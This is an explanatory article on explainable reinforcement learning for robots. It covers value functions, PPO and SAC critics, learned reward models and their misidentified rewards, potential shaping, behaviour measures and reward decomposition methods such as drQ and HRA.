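# Explaining reinforcement-learning robots: decomposed value functions and the limits of explaining neural policies

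## How a reinforcement-learning robot chooses its actions

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behavior to increase the scores it collects over time. Engineers use it for robots whose movements are hard to program by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of real-world results, describes four-legged walking as one of the mature uses. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had all reported using reinforcement learning in the control of their quadrupeds. At that time, its use in city driving had not progressed beyond simulation and restricted field tests.

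Training usually produces a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many learned weights, which turns sensor readings into movement commands many times a second. The network can work very well without anyone being able to understand its calculations. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to say why such systems act as they do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. One proposal is to explain the robot's objective and the future reward it predicts for each action, instead of every pattern in its movements. The robot would learn a separate prediction for each type of reward, so that people could understand the predictions. How well this can work depends on how the robot chooses its actions.

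### States, actions and rewards

A mobile robot in a factory might collect finished parts from machines and carry them to a storage area, along aisles that people also use. Research robots come fairly close to this. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge, 2026) ran two wheeled robots for a minute at a time in a six-by-six-metre arena with two machines and one drop-off point. The robots' arms stayed off, so "collecting" a part meant arriving at the machine. They had to avoid only each other and fixed objects, but *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) trains a robot to move among pedestrians.

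The **state** is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. A robot never has the whole state, only an observation. In the factory experiment, the observation includes the robot's own position, heading and velocity, whether it has a part, the machines' locations and which have parts ready, the other robot's location, and a sweep of distances from two LiDARs (laser range-finders). In the formulas below, $s$ stands for both state and observation, as in much of the literature.

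An **action** is the learned system's output, which here is a pair of velocities, one along each horizontal axis of the robot. A separate low-level controller turns the wheels to match these velocities. Tang and colleagues describe this division as typical of navigation. An explanation of the learned system therefore covers why the robot set off to the left, but not why a wheel slipped.

The **reward** is the score the robot receives after each action. Abdalwhab and colleagues add up eight terms: collecting a part, delivering one, starting a collision, remaining in a collision, progress towards a machine, progress towards the drop-off, parts left waiting, and time spent. The crowd robot gets +20 for reaching its goal and −20 for hitting a person or obstacle. When the nearest person or obstacle is closer than 0.9, it gets a penalty that grows as the gap shrinks. Otherwise, it gets 3.2 times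 the distance it has moved closer to the goal. Only one of these applies at each step, so the robot earns nothing for progress while it is too close to a person or obstacle.

A robot that chased the next reward alone would drive badly, so training aims at the **return**, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The **discount** $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. A **policy**, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that maps what the robot observes to an action or to action probabilities.

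What follows relies mainly on two further quantities. The **state value** $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the robot follows policy $\pi$. The **Q-value** $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot first takes action $a$ in state $s$, even if the policy would have chosen a different action, and then follows $\pi$. Q-values make it possible to compare one action with another.

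A made-up case shows how they work. Someone is standing partway down the aisle. Driving straight on reaches the goal on the third step nine times in ten, and one time in ten ends in a collision on the second step. Going round always reaches the goal, on the fifth step. Count only the +20 and the −20, and set $\gamma$ at 0.95:

$$Q(\text{straight}) = 0.9 \times 0.95^2 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 0.95 \times 20 \approx 14.3$$

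$$Q(\text{round}) = 0.95^4 \times 20 \approx 16.3$$

Going round has the higher value. But lowering $\gamma$ to 0.8 changes the two values to 9.9 and 8.2, and a robot that takes the higher one now accepts a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone, even though the collision penalty is the same. The discount is as much a part of the robot's objective as the rewards are, so an explanation that lists only the rewards is incomplete.

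Nobody can work out real Q-values by hand like this, because a trip has hundreds of steps and the outcomes are uncertain at each one. Learning algorithms rely on a consistency rule, the **Bellman equation**. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. In symbols, with $s'$ for the next state:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s')\right], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

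The rule lets an algorithm correct its estimate for one step against its estimate for the next, without waiting for the trip to end.

### When the value function picks the action

Q-learning, which dates from 1989, is the simplest design built on this. After every step it nudges the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

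$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Suppose the current estimate of an action's Q-value is 12, the step earns 1.6 for progress, and the best action at the new position has an estimate of 14. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the target is $1.6 + 13.3 = 14.9$, and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 moves the estimate from 12 to 12.29. After many such updates, the robot acts by looking up the Q-value of every available action and taking the action with the largest. During training, it also takes some actions at random to find out what they lead to. The robot has no separate policy, so it cannot choose an action without the value function.

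A robot can't compare every available action when its actions are continuous. A video game may offer a handful of buttons, but a velocity can take any value in a range. Dividing that range into steps soon becomes impractical. With just three settings per joint, a 29-joint humanoid would have about 69 trillion combinations to compare before each movement. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) note in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that the common remedy in continuous spaces is to use a second network to find the action with the highest estimated value.

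### When a separate network acts

That remedy leads to actor-critic methods, in which one network learns values and another learns the policy. Two are common in robotics, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, call PPO the de facto standard for training legged robots and report that a modified SAC matches it in simulation across seven legged platforms.

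In PPO the robot, or more often thousands of simulated copies of it, runs for a while under the current policy. The value network estimates how much return each state should have yielded, and the algorithm computes an **advantage** $\hat A$ for each action: how much better or worse things went than that estimate. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, the rest less so. To keep any one update from going too far, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective,

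$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, say, the objective stops paying for any increase beyond 20%. This sounds like a safety feature and is nothing of the kind. The textbook treatment in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive for a large change without forbidding the change, and that it gives no safety guarantee.

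SAC works more directly from Q-values. Its value network learns $Q(s,a)$ from a store of past experience, using a version of the Bellman equation. The algorithm then adjusts the policy network so that the actions it produces score highly on

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

The second term is a bonus for randomness, scaled by $\alpha$. So even the training target of a SAC policy is a compromise between high value and randomness.

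In both methods, the policy network chooses actions by itself after training. Abdalwhab and colleagues use their value network only during training. On the factory floor, the policy network takes in the robot's observation and outputs the centre of a bell curve over velocities, and the robot drives at exactly that velocity without looking up or comparing values.

In the actor-critic literature, the policy is called "the actor" and the value function "the critic", as Haarnoja and colleagues explain. The proposal to explain the actor uses "actor" more broadly, for the whole system that chooses the robot's actions, including its objective, value estimates and decision rule. From here on, **actor** means only this whole system. The network that maps observations to actions is the **policy network**, and the learned estimate of future reward used to train it is the **critic**.

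### What a value-based explanation can claim

If a worker asks why the factory robot swung wide around them, an engineer could answer, "It rated going around at 16.3 and going straight at 14.3."

That sentence literally describes how a Q-learning robot made its choice. The robot compared those two numbers and took the action with the larger one. The numbers may be bad predictions, and the network that produced them may be unreadable, but the comparison did determine the action, so the explanation is **faithful** in what it covers.

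Saying that a soft actor-critic (SAC) robot went round because that action was rated higher describes its training. The critic may well rate going round higher, and the algorithm did push the policy network towards actions the critic rated highly. But the network on the robot turned LiDAR readings into a velocity without using the critic's ratings, and it can choose an action the critic rates lower. There is still a reasonable argument for trusting the critic. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it converges on the best policy in the permitted family. The proof covers an idealised case with a finite set of actions and exact tables of values. They write that running the two steps to convergence with neural networks would take too much computation, so the practical algorithm alternates between partial updates for each step.

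PPO makes the robot's choice harder for the engineer to explain. The critic in the factory experiment estimates $V$, a single number for the whole situation, so it gives no separate values for going straight and going round. The critic in *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026), a study of walking robots, also estimates $V$. Before anyone could answer the worker, they would have to learn Q-values for the finished policy.

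A further problem is that designers often give the critic information the robot will not have, since the critic is needed only in simulation. *FlashSAC* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk blind and then set it to climb 15-centimetre stairs. During training, the critic received height maps of the ground and the state of the feet's contacts. If the robot shortened its step, an explanation based on that critic might well cite a stair ahead, which the policy network could not perceive.

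### Why the policy network is hard to read

The critic may not reliably explain the robot's actions, but the policy network is also hard to interpret, first because of its inputs. The LiDAR-guided robot in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) observes a row of processed range readings, the distance and angle to its goal, and its own two velocities. None of these inputs represents a concept such as "person" or "doorway". If the network responds differently to people and pillars, the difference comes from a combination of range readings that nobody specified or named. Training even adjusts a parameter in the conversion from raw distance to network input.

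Abdalwhab and colleagues give their network more structure than most, with separate branches for the LiDAR scan, the machines, the storage area and the other robots. An engineer can therefore tell which branch a number came from, but not what the number means. Retraining the network without one of its inputs is a cruder but informative test. In simulation, collisions rose by 21% without LiDAR and by 13% without velocities. This shows that the inputs matter on average, but not why the robot made any particular swerve.

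Time also makes a robot's actions harder to explain. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, contrast reinforcement-learning systems with classifiers, which label each input separately, so an explanation only has to identify the parts of the input that mattered. A robot's current state depends on its earlier actions, and the reward that justifies an action may come many actions later. If a turn was worth making because a part would be ready by the time the robot arrived, identifying the LiDAR beams that most affected the turn would not show this.

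Bystanders also cannot see the robot's objective. A worker who watches a loaded robot drive past a waiting part might report a fault, and hours of watching might not reveal the reason. One line of the reward function would explain it. In the factory experiment, the penalty for uncollected parts applies only to robots carrying nothing, so a loaded robot has no incentive to stop.

### Explaining afterwards, or building to be read

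Saulières distinguishes two approaches to explaining a policy. A **post-hoc explanation** is produced after training, from an actor that wasn't designed to provide one. A model that is **legible by design**, such as a policy written as a short set of rules, can be explained by reading it. The survey lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a readable copy, often a decision tree, to imitate an opaque policy. If the original network still controls the robot, such a copy doesn't make the robot legible, because it explains the robot's actions only where the copy and the network agree.

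*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) states that value functions and policies "provide little insight into the agent's decision-making". An ordinary value function might output 16.3, for example, without showing which types of reward contributed to that number. Designers can make the estimates legible by choosing, before training, to split them by type of reward. A Q-learning robot also uses these estimates to choose its actions. In a PPO or SAC robot, however, they belong to the critic, and the separate network that steers the robot around the worker remains as opaque as before.

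## Why the actor may be easier to explain than its behaviour

The critic may not describe the network that steers the robot, so there has to be a reason to explain the robot through its objective and value estimates. The main reason is that describing what the robot does is even harder. **Behaviour** here means the recurring patterns of action that appear when an actor acts in an environment, so it depends on both. If the factory moves its storage area or puts more people on the night shift, the robot will take new routes and stop in new places, even though its network is unchanged. A list of its old patterns would no longer be accurate, and it was never complete, because situations that nobody has seen can always arise in the aisles.

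A robot's objective can be much shorter to describe than its behaviour. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway with one other car. Varying the goal and the other car's position and speed produced 21,216 situations. The car's objective consisted of five weights, for distance to the other car, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal, and these weights determine the best course in every situation. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the situations fall into four classes with two manoeuvres in each, such as merging in front of the other car or behind it. A rough summary of the behaviour would therefore also be short, but it wouldn't tell a passenger which manoeuvre to expect.

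*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) argues that an agent's objective can be easier to describe than its behaviour, using an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict that you will reach the airport even though you can't predict any of the turns. Russell had taken a similar view with Andrew Ng twenty years earlier. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes them calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Michaud and colleagues also expect the advantage of reading the objective to grow, because human objectives should stay about as complicated as they are now while the policies of more capable agents could become much more complicated. They did not measure this.

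The passenger's prediction also depends on the driver knowing the way, though. A badly trained robot can have a clear objective and still drive into a shelf, and Michaud and colleagues accept that finding such failures means studying the policy. The passenger also cares only about arriving, whereas a pedestrian cares about the turns along the way. Similarly, a worker in the aisle gains little from knowing that the robot is heading for the storage area, and would rather know how it trades time against clearance. That trade-off is also part of the objective, but "go to the storage area" leaves it out.

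Designers of walking humanoids have often used objectives with more than 20 reward terms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fewer than ten and ran the resulting policies on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Their terms reward following a commanded speed and turn rate, lifting the feet to a target height, and not falling. They penalise extreme poses, badly placed feet, a tilted torso and jerky commands. No term specifically rewards recovering from a shove, yet in simulation the robots learned to keep walking when shoved every one to three seconds. This fits the idea that a robot can pursue a short objective by complicated means.

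The objective includes more than the list of reward terms. Seo and colleagues increase the penalties during training, end an attempt when the torso touches the ground, and use a discount factor of 0.97 for walking but 0.99 for copying human movements. *OmniRetarget* (2025) needs only five reward terms for humanoids that carry objects, because the robot has a clean reference motion to follow. That motion specifies much of the detail that the reward would otherwise have to, so an explanation of the robot's objective would have to show the motion as well.

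### Reading a learned reward

Somebody wrote down each of these objectives. Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down in many real tasks, which is why engineers also train **reward models**, neural networks that learn to predict the reward from examples or human judgements. These networks can learn the wrong cue. A brake indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, so a reward model might learn to reward braking when the light is on, whatever is in the road. A reward model also consists of learned weights, like a policy network, so it may be no easier to understand.

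Michaud and colleagues tried to interpret learned reward models, starting with a toy world of 11-by-11-pixel images. An agent moves towards a goal block, which appears at random in one of two opposite corners, and earns 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. They trained a reward model on the correct rewards for an expert's moves, which should be easier than learning from people. For each move, the model received an image from before and an image from after. They calculated how strongly each pixel affected the model's output and found that it was sensitive almost entirely to the "after" image. But the true reward also depends on the "before" image, which is needed to locate the goal.

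They guessed that the model had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if not. This rule gave the right answer during training because an agent standing on the goal hides it. Tests on handmade images confirmed the guess. With no goal anywhere, the output was close to 1. With two goals and the agent standing on one, it was close to 0, and with many goals it was a large negative number.

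The reward model had learned the wrong rule, and people could work out that rule and state it in one sentence. This is good evidence for the simplicity argument, though only in a toy world. It was harder to predict what an agent would do with the rule. Michaud and colleagues put goals in both corners permanently and trained new policies with PPO. The model now gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. The policies still did almost as well as ones trained on the true reward, because standing on a goal scored higher than standing anywhere else. An engineer could therefore have read the reward model and wrongly predicted that the policies would fail.

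The forecast would be right in a different environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. The reward model would reward the agent for touching the object, and the true reward would be zero from then on. Whether the flaw matters therefore depends on the environment, which the simplicity argument was supposed to leave out.

Two Atari games gave a similar result. Michaud and colleagues blurred parts of the screen to see which most affected a reward model's output. In Breakout it was the ball, and in Seaquest it was the score display. Seaquest updates the score at the moment the player earns a reward, so a model can detect the change without learning anything about the game. Breakout updates the score one step too late for this to work. When they removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest model's output became noisy, yet a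 policy trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. The Breakout model, which responded to the ball, produced a policy that scored 90, compared with 259 for one trained on the true reward. Two games are too few to settle much, but these results don't support the idea that a sensible-looking reward model will train a better policy.

A reward model can also do well in testing and still train a poor policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for simulated robot arms on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of movements. The models picked the better movement in 93% to 98% of new pairs. In one task, the arm brings a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached from the front, and the model learned a signed distance in which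 a spoon behind the head counts as closer than one at the mouth. The arm therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the head. It succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for an arm trained on the true reward. In a task where the arm scratches an itch, the success rates were 1% with the learned reward and 97% with the true one.

The reward models rated these bad policies above the good ones, so the training had worked and the objective was wrong. The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem, but inspecting the objective would have helped. A plot of the reward against the spoon's position could have shown that the reward kept rising after the spoon passed the mouth.

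Some newer robots have objectives that nobody could plot like this, because their designers use large vision-language models, which process video and text, to score each attempt. In the tests in *RoboReward* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open, and 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel. "Open the drawer" is a short objective, but the robot learns from the scores. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes most of them as black boxes. Researchers have begun to build tools for looking inside them, such as *reward-lens* (2026), which was tested on two models that score text. For robots, *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) trains a second model to estimate when the reward model is scoring an imagined video too generously. This may catch an inflated score, but it doesn't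 make the objective easier to read.

### Why different rewards can produce the same behaviour

The toy agent did well on a faulty reward because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, has no effect on which action is best. A less obvious case is **potential shaping**. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

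$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This can make a reward function look completely different. But over a whole trip, almost everything added cancels out:

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero where a trip ends, only the potential of the starting state is left. The robot can't change where it started, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, point out that this holds however the environment responds to the robot's actions.

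The same cancellation applies to Q-values, because every action's Q-value in a state falls by the same $\Phi(s)$. Going round the worker had a value of 16.3 and going straight had 14.3. If the robot's current position has a potential of 10, these become 6.3 and 4.3. The difference is still 2, so the robot still goes round. An explanation should therefore rely on the difference between two actions' values, because 16.3 means little by itself.

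Rewards for progress resemble potential shaping but don't always meet its definition. With no discounting, if the crowd robot earned its progress reward at every step, the reward would be exactly potential shaping, with a potential of −3.2 times the remaining distance. But the robot loses this reward near people, so it can affect which route is best and belongs in an explanation of the robot's behaviour, not just its training.

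Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out every change to a reward function that keeps the same set of best policies, for idealised environments with finitely many states and actions. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, to act as its new value. The new reward $R'$ keeps the same best policies if some choice of $\Psi$ satisfies

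$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every action, with the two sides equal for exactly those actions that were best before. The other actions must fall short, but they can fall short by any amount. A robot that always gives people plenty of room might have a collision penalty of 20 or of 20,000, and watching it would not reveal which. The difference could matter a great deal on the day that every available route carries some risk.

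Behaviour alone gives limited information about an objective because different reward functions can make the same policy the best one. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the whole set of such reward functions for a given policy. Engineers who want to explain a robot's objective are better off taking it from the training code than inferring it from the robot's movements.

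Rewards that are equivalent in a simulator can also differ in the real world, so a reward model that looks right in simulation could be badly wrong in a factory. Suppose that, in simulation, a worker steps out one time in ten when the robot enters a certain aisle. One reward function gives −20 when that happens and 0 when it doesn't. Another gives −2 for entering the aisle, whatever happens next. Both average −2, so they produce identical Q-values. If workers in the real factory step out half the time, the first averages −10 and the second still averages −2. Skalse and colleagues prove that this gap can be as large as you like wherever the real environment responds differently from the simulated one, provided that the reward can depend on the state the action leads to.

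Equivalence also lets people replace a confusing reward with a simpler one. Jenner and Gleave search for the potential that makes a reward function as sparse or as smooth as possible, then plot the result. In a 10-by-10 toy world, they added three kinds of shaping, one of them random, to a simple goal reward, and their method recovered something close to the original each time. It helped much less with learned rewards, which stayed noisy. They think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in what the models had learned. They also warn that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn. An imperfect learning algorithm can learn different policies from two rewards that share the same best policy, and every robot so far has been trained with an imperfect algorithm. Even a correct reward can produce a policy that pursues something else, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

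### When the pattern is what needs explaining

Knowing a robot's objective should help people predict what it will do. Huang and colleagues tested this by showing people examples of their simulated car's driving, chosen to reveal its objective, and asking them to pick out its driving style in new situations. People did well on manoeuvres they had already seen. If they had seen the car merge behind another car but never in front, they tended to assume it always merged behind, and they did worse than people who had seen neither. Examples chosen to reveal the objective beat randomly chosen ones by a statistically significant margin only when they also covered every manoeuvre. Nobody told the participants the five weights, so the study doesn't show how well a stated objective would have worked. But people seem to base their predictions at least partly on what they have seen a robot do, rather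 than on its objective alone.

In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue that these habits most need explaining. One of their examples is a grocery warehouse where three robots collided in 2021 and started a massive fire. Observers had seen the robots "play chicken", driving at each other at high speed and turning away at the last moment. The warehouse's operators need to know why the robots keep doing this. Investigating the one collision might turn up causes specific to that day, while an explanation of the entire policy would cover unrelated tasks such as stacking boxes and scanning barcodes. The robots' objective doesn't describe actions at all.

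Explaining a single action sometimes can't reveal what is wrong with a system's behaviour. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well, except that it plays "The Final Countdown" for 10% of all requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so the fault is visible only when someone counts how often it is played. The same may be true of a factory robot that passes one worker a little briskly.

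Behaviour in this sense has four properties. It consists of actions, it recurs across many episodes, it comes in degrees, and it has a limited scope. Rachum and colleagues capture all four with a **behaviour measure**, which is any function that turns a policy into a number:

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all policies, and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. They apply the four properties to a warehouse robot that moves too fast towards human workers. They don't write out a measure for it, but one in the style of their other examples is easy to construct. Collect a fixed set of observations, $D$, in which a worker is close ahead, and average the forward speed $v_\pi(o)$ that the policy commands in each:

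$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\left[v_\pi(o)\right]$$

If $D$ contained three observations and the robot's commands were 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 metres per second, $m$ would be 0.8. The question "Why does the robot rush at people?" would then become "Why is $m$ as high as 0.8?" If retraining lowered the commands to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, $m$ would fall to 0.3. The measure can also describe a single decision, for instance as the probability of going straight minus the probability of going round in one observation.

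Calculating $m$ requires only the policy network's outputs on a fixed set of observations, so an engineer can work out how each weight in the network affects $m$ without running the robot. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could use this. The first would look for the training experiences that raised $m$, which might come from a simulator in which workers always jumped aside. The second would find the smallest change to the policy that lowers $m$ to a chosen level, and the third would divide $m$ among the robot's inputs using Shapley values. Rachum and colleagues define the problem and supply driving software for studying it, but they do not implement any explanation method.

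The measure also depends on someone choosing good observations. In an example from Rachum and colleagues, one policy changes lanes to overtake when it is 20 metres behind the car in front, and another waits until 10 metres. A measure built on the 20-metre case could miss the second policy's overtaking. Some policies never encounter the chosen observations, so what they would do there may be meaningless. More fundamentally, people can only measure patterns they have thought of. By contrast, someone could have found the signed distance in the feeding robot's reward before the arm had moved.

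### Which questions each kind of explanation answers

Rachum and colleagues took the papers in three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning, including an earlier version of Saulières's, grouped them by what each paper tries to explain, and counted the papers in each group. The questions below adapt their categories to the factory robot.

| What the explanation is about | A question it answers | Papers |
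|---|---|---|
| Policy | How does the robot decide what to do in general? | 192 |
| Action | Why did it swing left just now? | 105 |
| Learning | How did training lead it to drive this way? | 17 |
| Trajectory | Which moments made this delivery late? | 11 |
| Objective | What is it trying to achieve? | 3 |
| A chosen behaviour | Why does it keep approaching people too fast? | None |

Fewer than 1% of the papers counted try to explain the objective, and Saulières has no separate category for it. But these figures describe what researchers want to explain, which can differ from what they use to explain it. Rachum and colleagues insist on this distinction, so they place a 2019 method that splits Q-values by type of reward under "action" because it answers questions about single actions, even though its answers come from the actor's objective and value estimates.

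Rachum and colleagues' driving example works the same way. A simulated car on a four-lane highway loses 1 point for a collision and gains up to 0.4 for speed and 0.1 for keeping right. It first learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and the share of drives it survived rose from 4% to 85%. Then it learned to speed up, and collisions increased. The researchers chose six observations in which the car was about to cause a crash and built a behaviour measure from them. But they use the reward to explain why collisions increased, because the car gained more points from the extra speed than it lost from the extra collisions.

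Studying behaviour therefore helps most in choosing which questions to ask, and studying the actor helps most in answering them. A safety engineer with a log of near misses should ask about the pattern, and may well find that two reward terms and a discount factor explain it. A worker who asks about one swerve needs a comparison of values for the actions available at that moment, because the objective is too general to explain it. Before training, there is no behaviour to measure, so the objective is all that anyone can check.

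## Splitting the value function by type of reward

The factory robot's Q-values, 16.3 for going round the worker and 14.3 for going straight, don't show why going round scores higher. Going round might have been quicker, or going straight might have risked a collision. **Reward decomposition** means learning a separate Q-value for each reward component, a meaningful part of the total reward such as progress, collision or energy.

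The aisle example counted only the goal and collision rewards, so its Q-values are easy to split:

| Discount | Action | Goal | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Straight | 16.2 | −1.9 | 14.3 |
| 0.95 | Round | 16.3 | 0 | 16.3 |
| 0.8 | Straight | 11.5 | −1.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.8 | Round | 8.2 | 0 | 8.2 |

With a discount of 0.95, the goal is worth almost the same either way, so the collision accounts for nearly all of the difference. With 0.8, the collision still counts against going straight, but arriving sooner is worth 3.3 more and outweighs it. The split shows that the robot still predicts the collision but drives straight on anyway, while the totals show only that its choice has changed.

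### Why the parts add up

Suppose the reward is a sum of components, $R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$. Putting this sum into the definition of the Q-value gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_c \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

The middle step relies on linearity of expectation, the rule that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the quantities affect one another. Driving faster might bring more progress and more collisions, but the two Q-values would still add up exactly to the total.

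Every component must use the same discount, and every $Q_c^\pi$ must be calculated with the robot following the same policy $\pi$ afterwards. A component can be as complicated as the designer likes, but the components must combine by addition. The crowd robot's reward qualifies, because terms that don't apply at a given step count as zero. Its labels need care, though, because the robot gets no progress reward near people. Part of the value lost by crowding them would therefore appear under "progress".

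In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) designed agents around this sum. They wanted to build complex agents out of simpler ones, some of which could ignore much of the state. Each subagent had its own reward function and learned its own Q-values. A central arbitrator added up the Q-values for each action and took the action with the highest total. The whole agent reached the best overall policy when the subagents used Sarsa, a method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, but not when they used ordinary Q-learning.

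### Three ways to learn the parts

Q-learning causes trouble because it assumes that the best available action comes next, and different components can have different best actions. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compared three methods that share one update:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_c(s,a) + \eta\left(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\right)$$

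They differ only in the next action, $a'$:

- **HRA** (hybrid reward architecture) uses the action that is best for component $c$ alone.
- **drSARSA**, which follows Russell and Zimdars, uses the action the agent really takes next, including the random actions it tries during training.
- **drQ** (decomposed reward Q-learning) uses the action with the highest total over all components, and updates every component with that same action.

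Suppose that at the next position the robot can swing left or right. Left has a Q-value of 5 for progress and −4 for collision, a total of 1. Right has 2 and 0, a total of 2. HRA takes the maximum for each reward type separately, 5 for progress from left and 0 for collision from right. These add up to 5, a higher total than either action has. The sum of separate maxima is never less than the maximum of the sum, so HRA tends to overestimate. drQ selects right, the action with the higher total, and uses its values of 2 and 0.

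If the robot acts at random one time in ten during training, it goes left 5% of the time, and drSARSA learns values of 2.15 for progress and −0.2 for collision. These values are correct for the robot in training. Once the random actions stop, the robot always goes right, and the −0.2 refers to a risk it no longer takes. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing the randomness during training wouldn't solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the robot rejects, and the robot has to try those actions to learn their values.

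Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) designed HRA to speed up learning rather than to explain decisions. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, they expected simpler value functions to be easier to learn. In a toy task, an agent collected five fruits scattered among ten possible places on a grid, and a network with one output per place clearly beat an identical network that learned only the total. They state that the summed values generally don't lead to the best policy. In the fruit task, they got their best results by having every output estimate the value of moving at random. Those values do add up correctly, because they all assume the same policy, but the agent never follows that policy.

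For drQ, Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that every component converges to its correct value under the best overall policy. The proof applies when values are stored in a table, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state and the learning rate to shrink suitably. The usual proof for Q-learning relies on each update bringing the estimates closer to the right answer. A single component lacks this property early on, because the action with the highest total can keep changing, but they show that it gains the property after a finite number of updates. Intuitively, once the totals are accurate enough to identify the right actions, each component only has to evaluate a fixed policy. The correct components can still be ambiguous if two actions tie. For example, a fast, risky route and a slow, safe one could have the same total, and the split would depend on which one the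 robot takes.

They tested all three methods in Cliffworld, a simulated grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars worth 10, and two treasures worth 1 and 15. Reaching a treasure, a cliff or the monster ends the game. The grid is small enough to calculate every component's true value. The neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA both learned the best policy, which goes around the cliffs to the larger treasure, and their component values were almost exactly right. HRA failed to learn the policy, and its values were far from the true ones.

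In the cell directly below the large treasure, the HRA agent moved right, hit the wall, and stayed there until time ran out. Moving up earns 15 and ends the game. For moving right, the treasure component is still about 14.9, because it is calculated as if the agent will go up next. The gold component is calculated as if the agent will go and fetch the gold. The agent can't do both, but the two values are added together, so moving right has a higher total value than taking the treasure. Hitting the wall leaves the agent in the same cell with the same values, so it moves right again.

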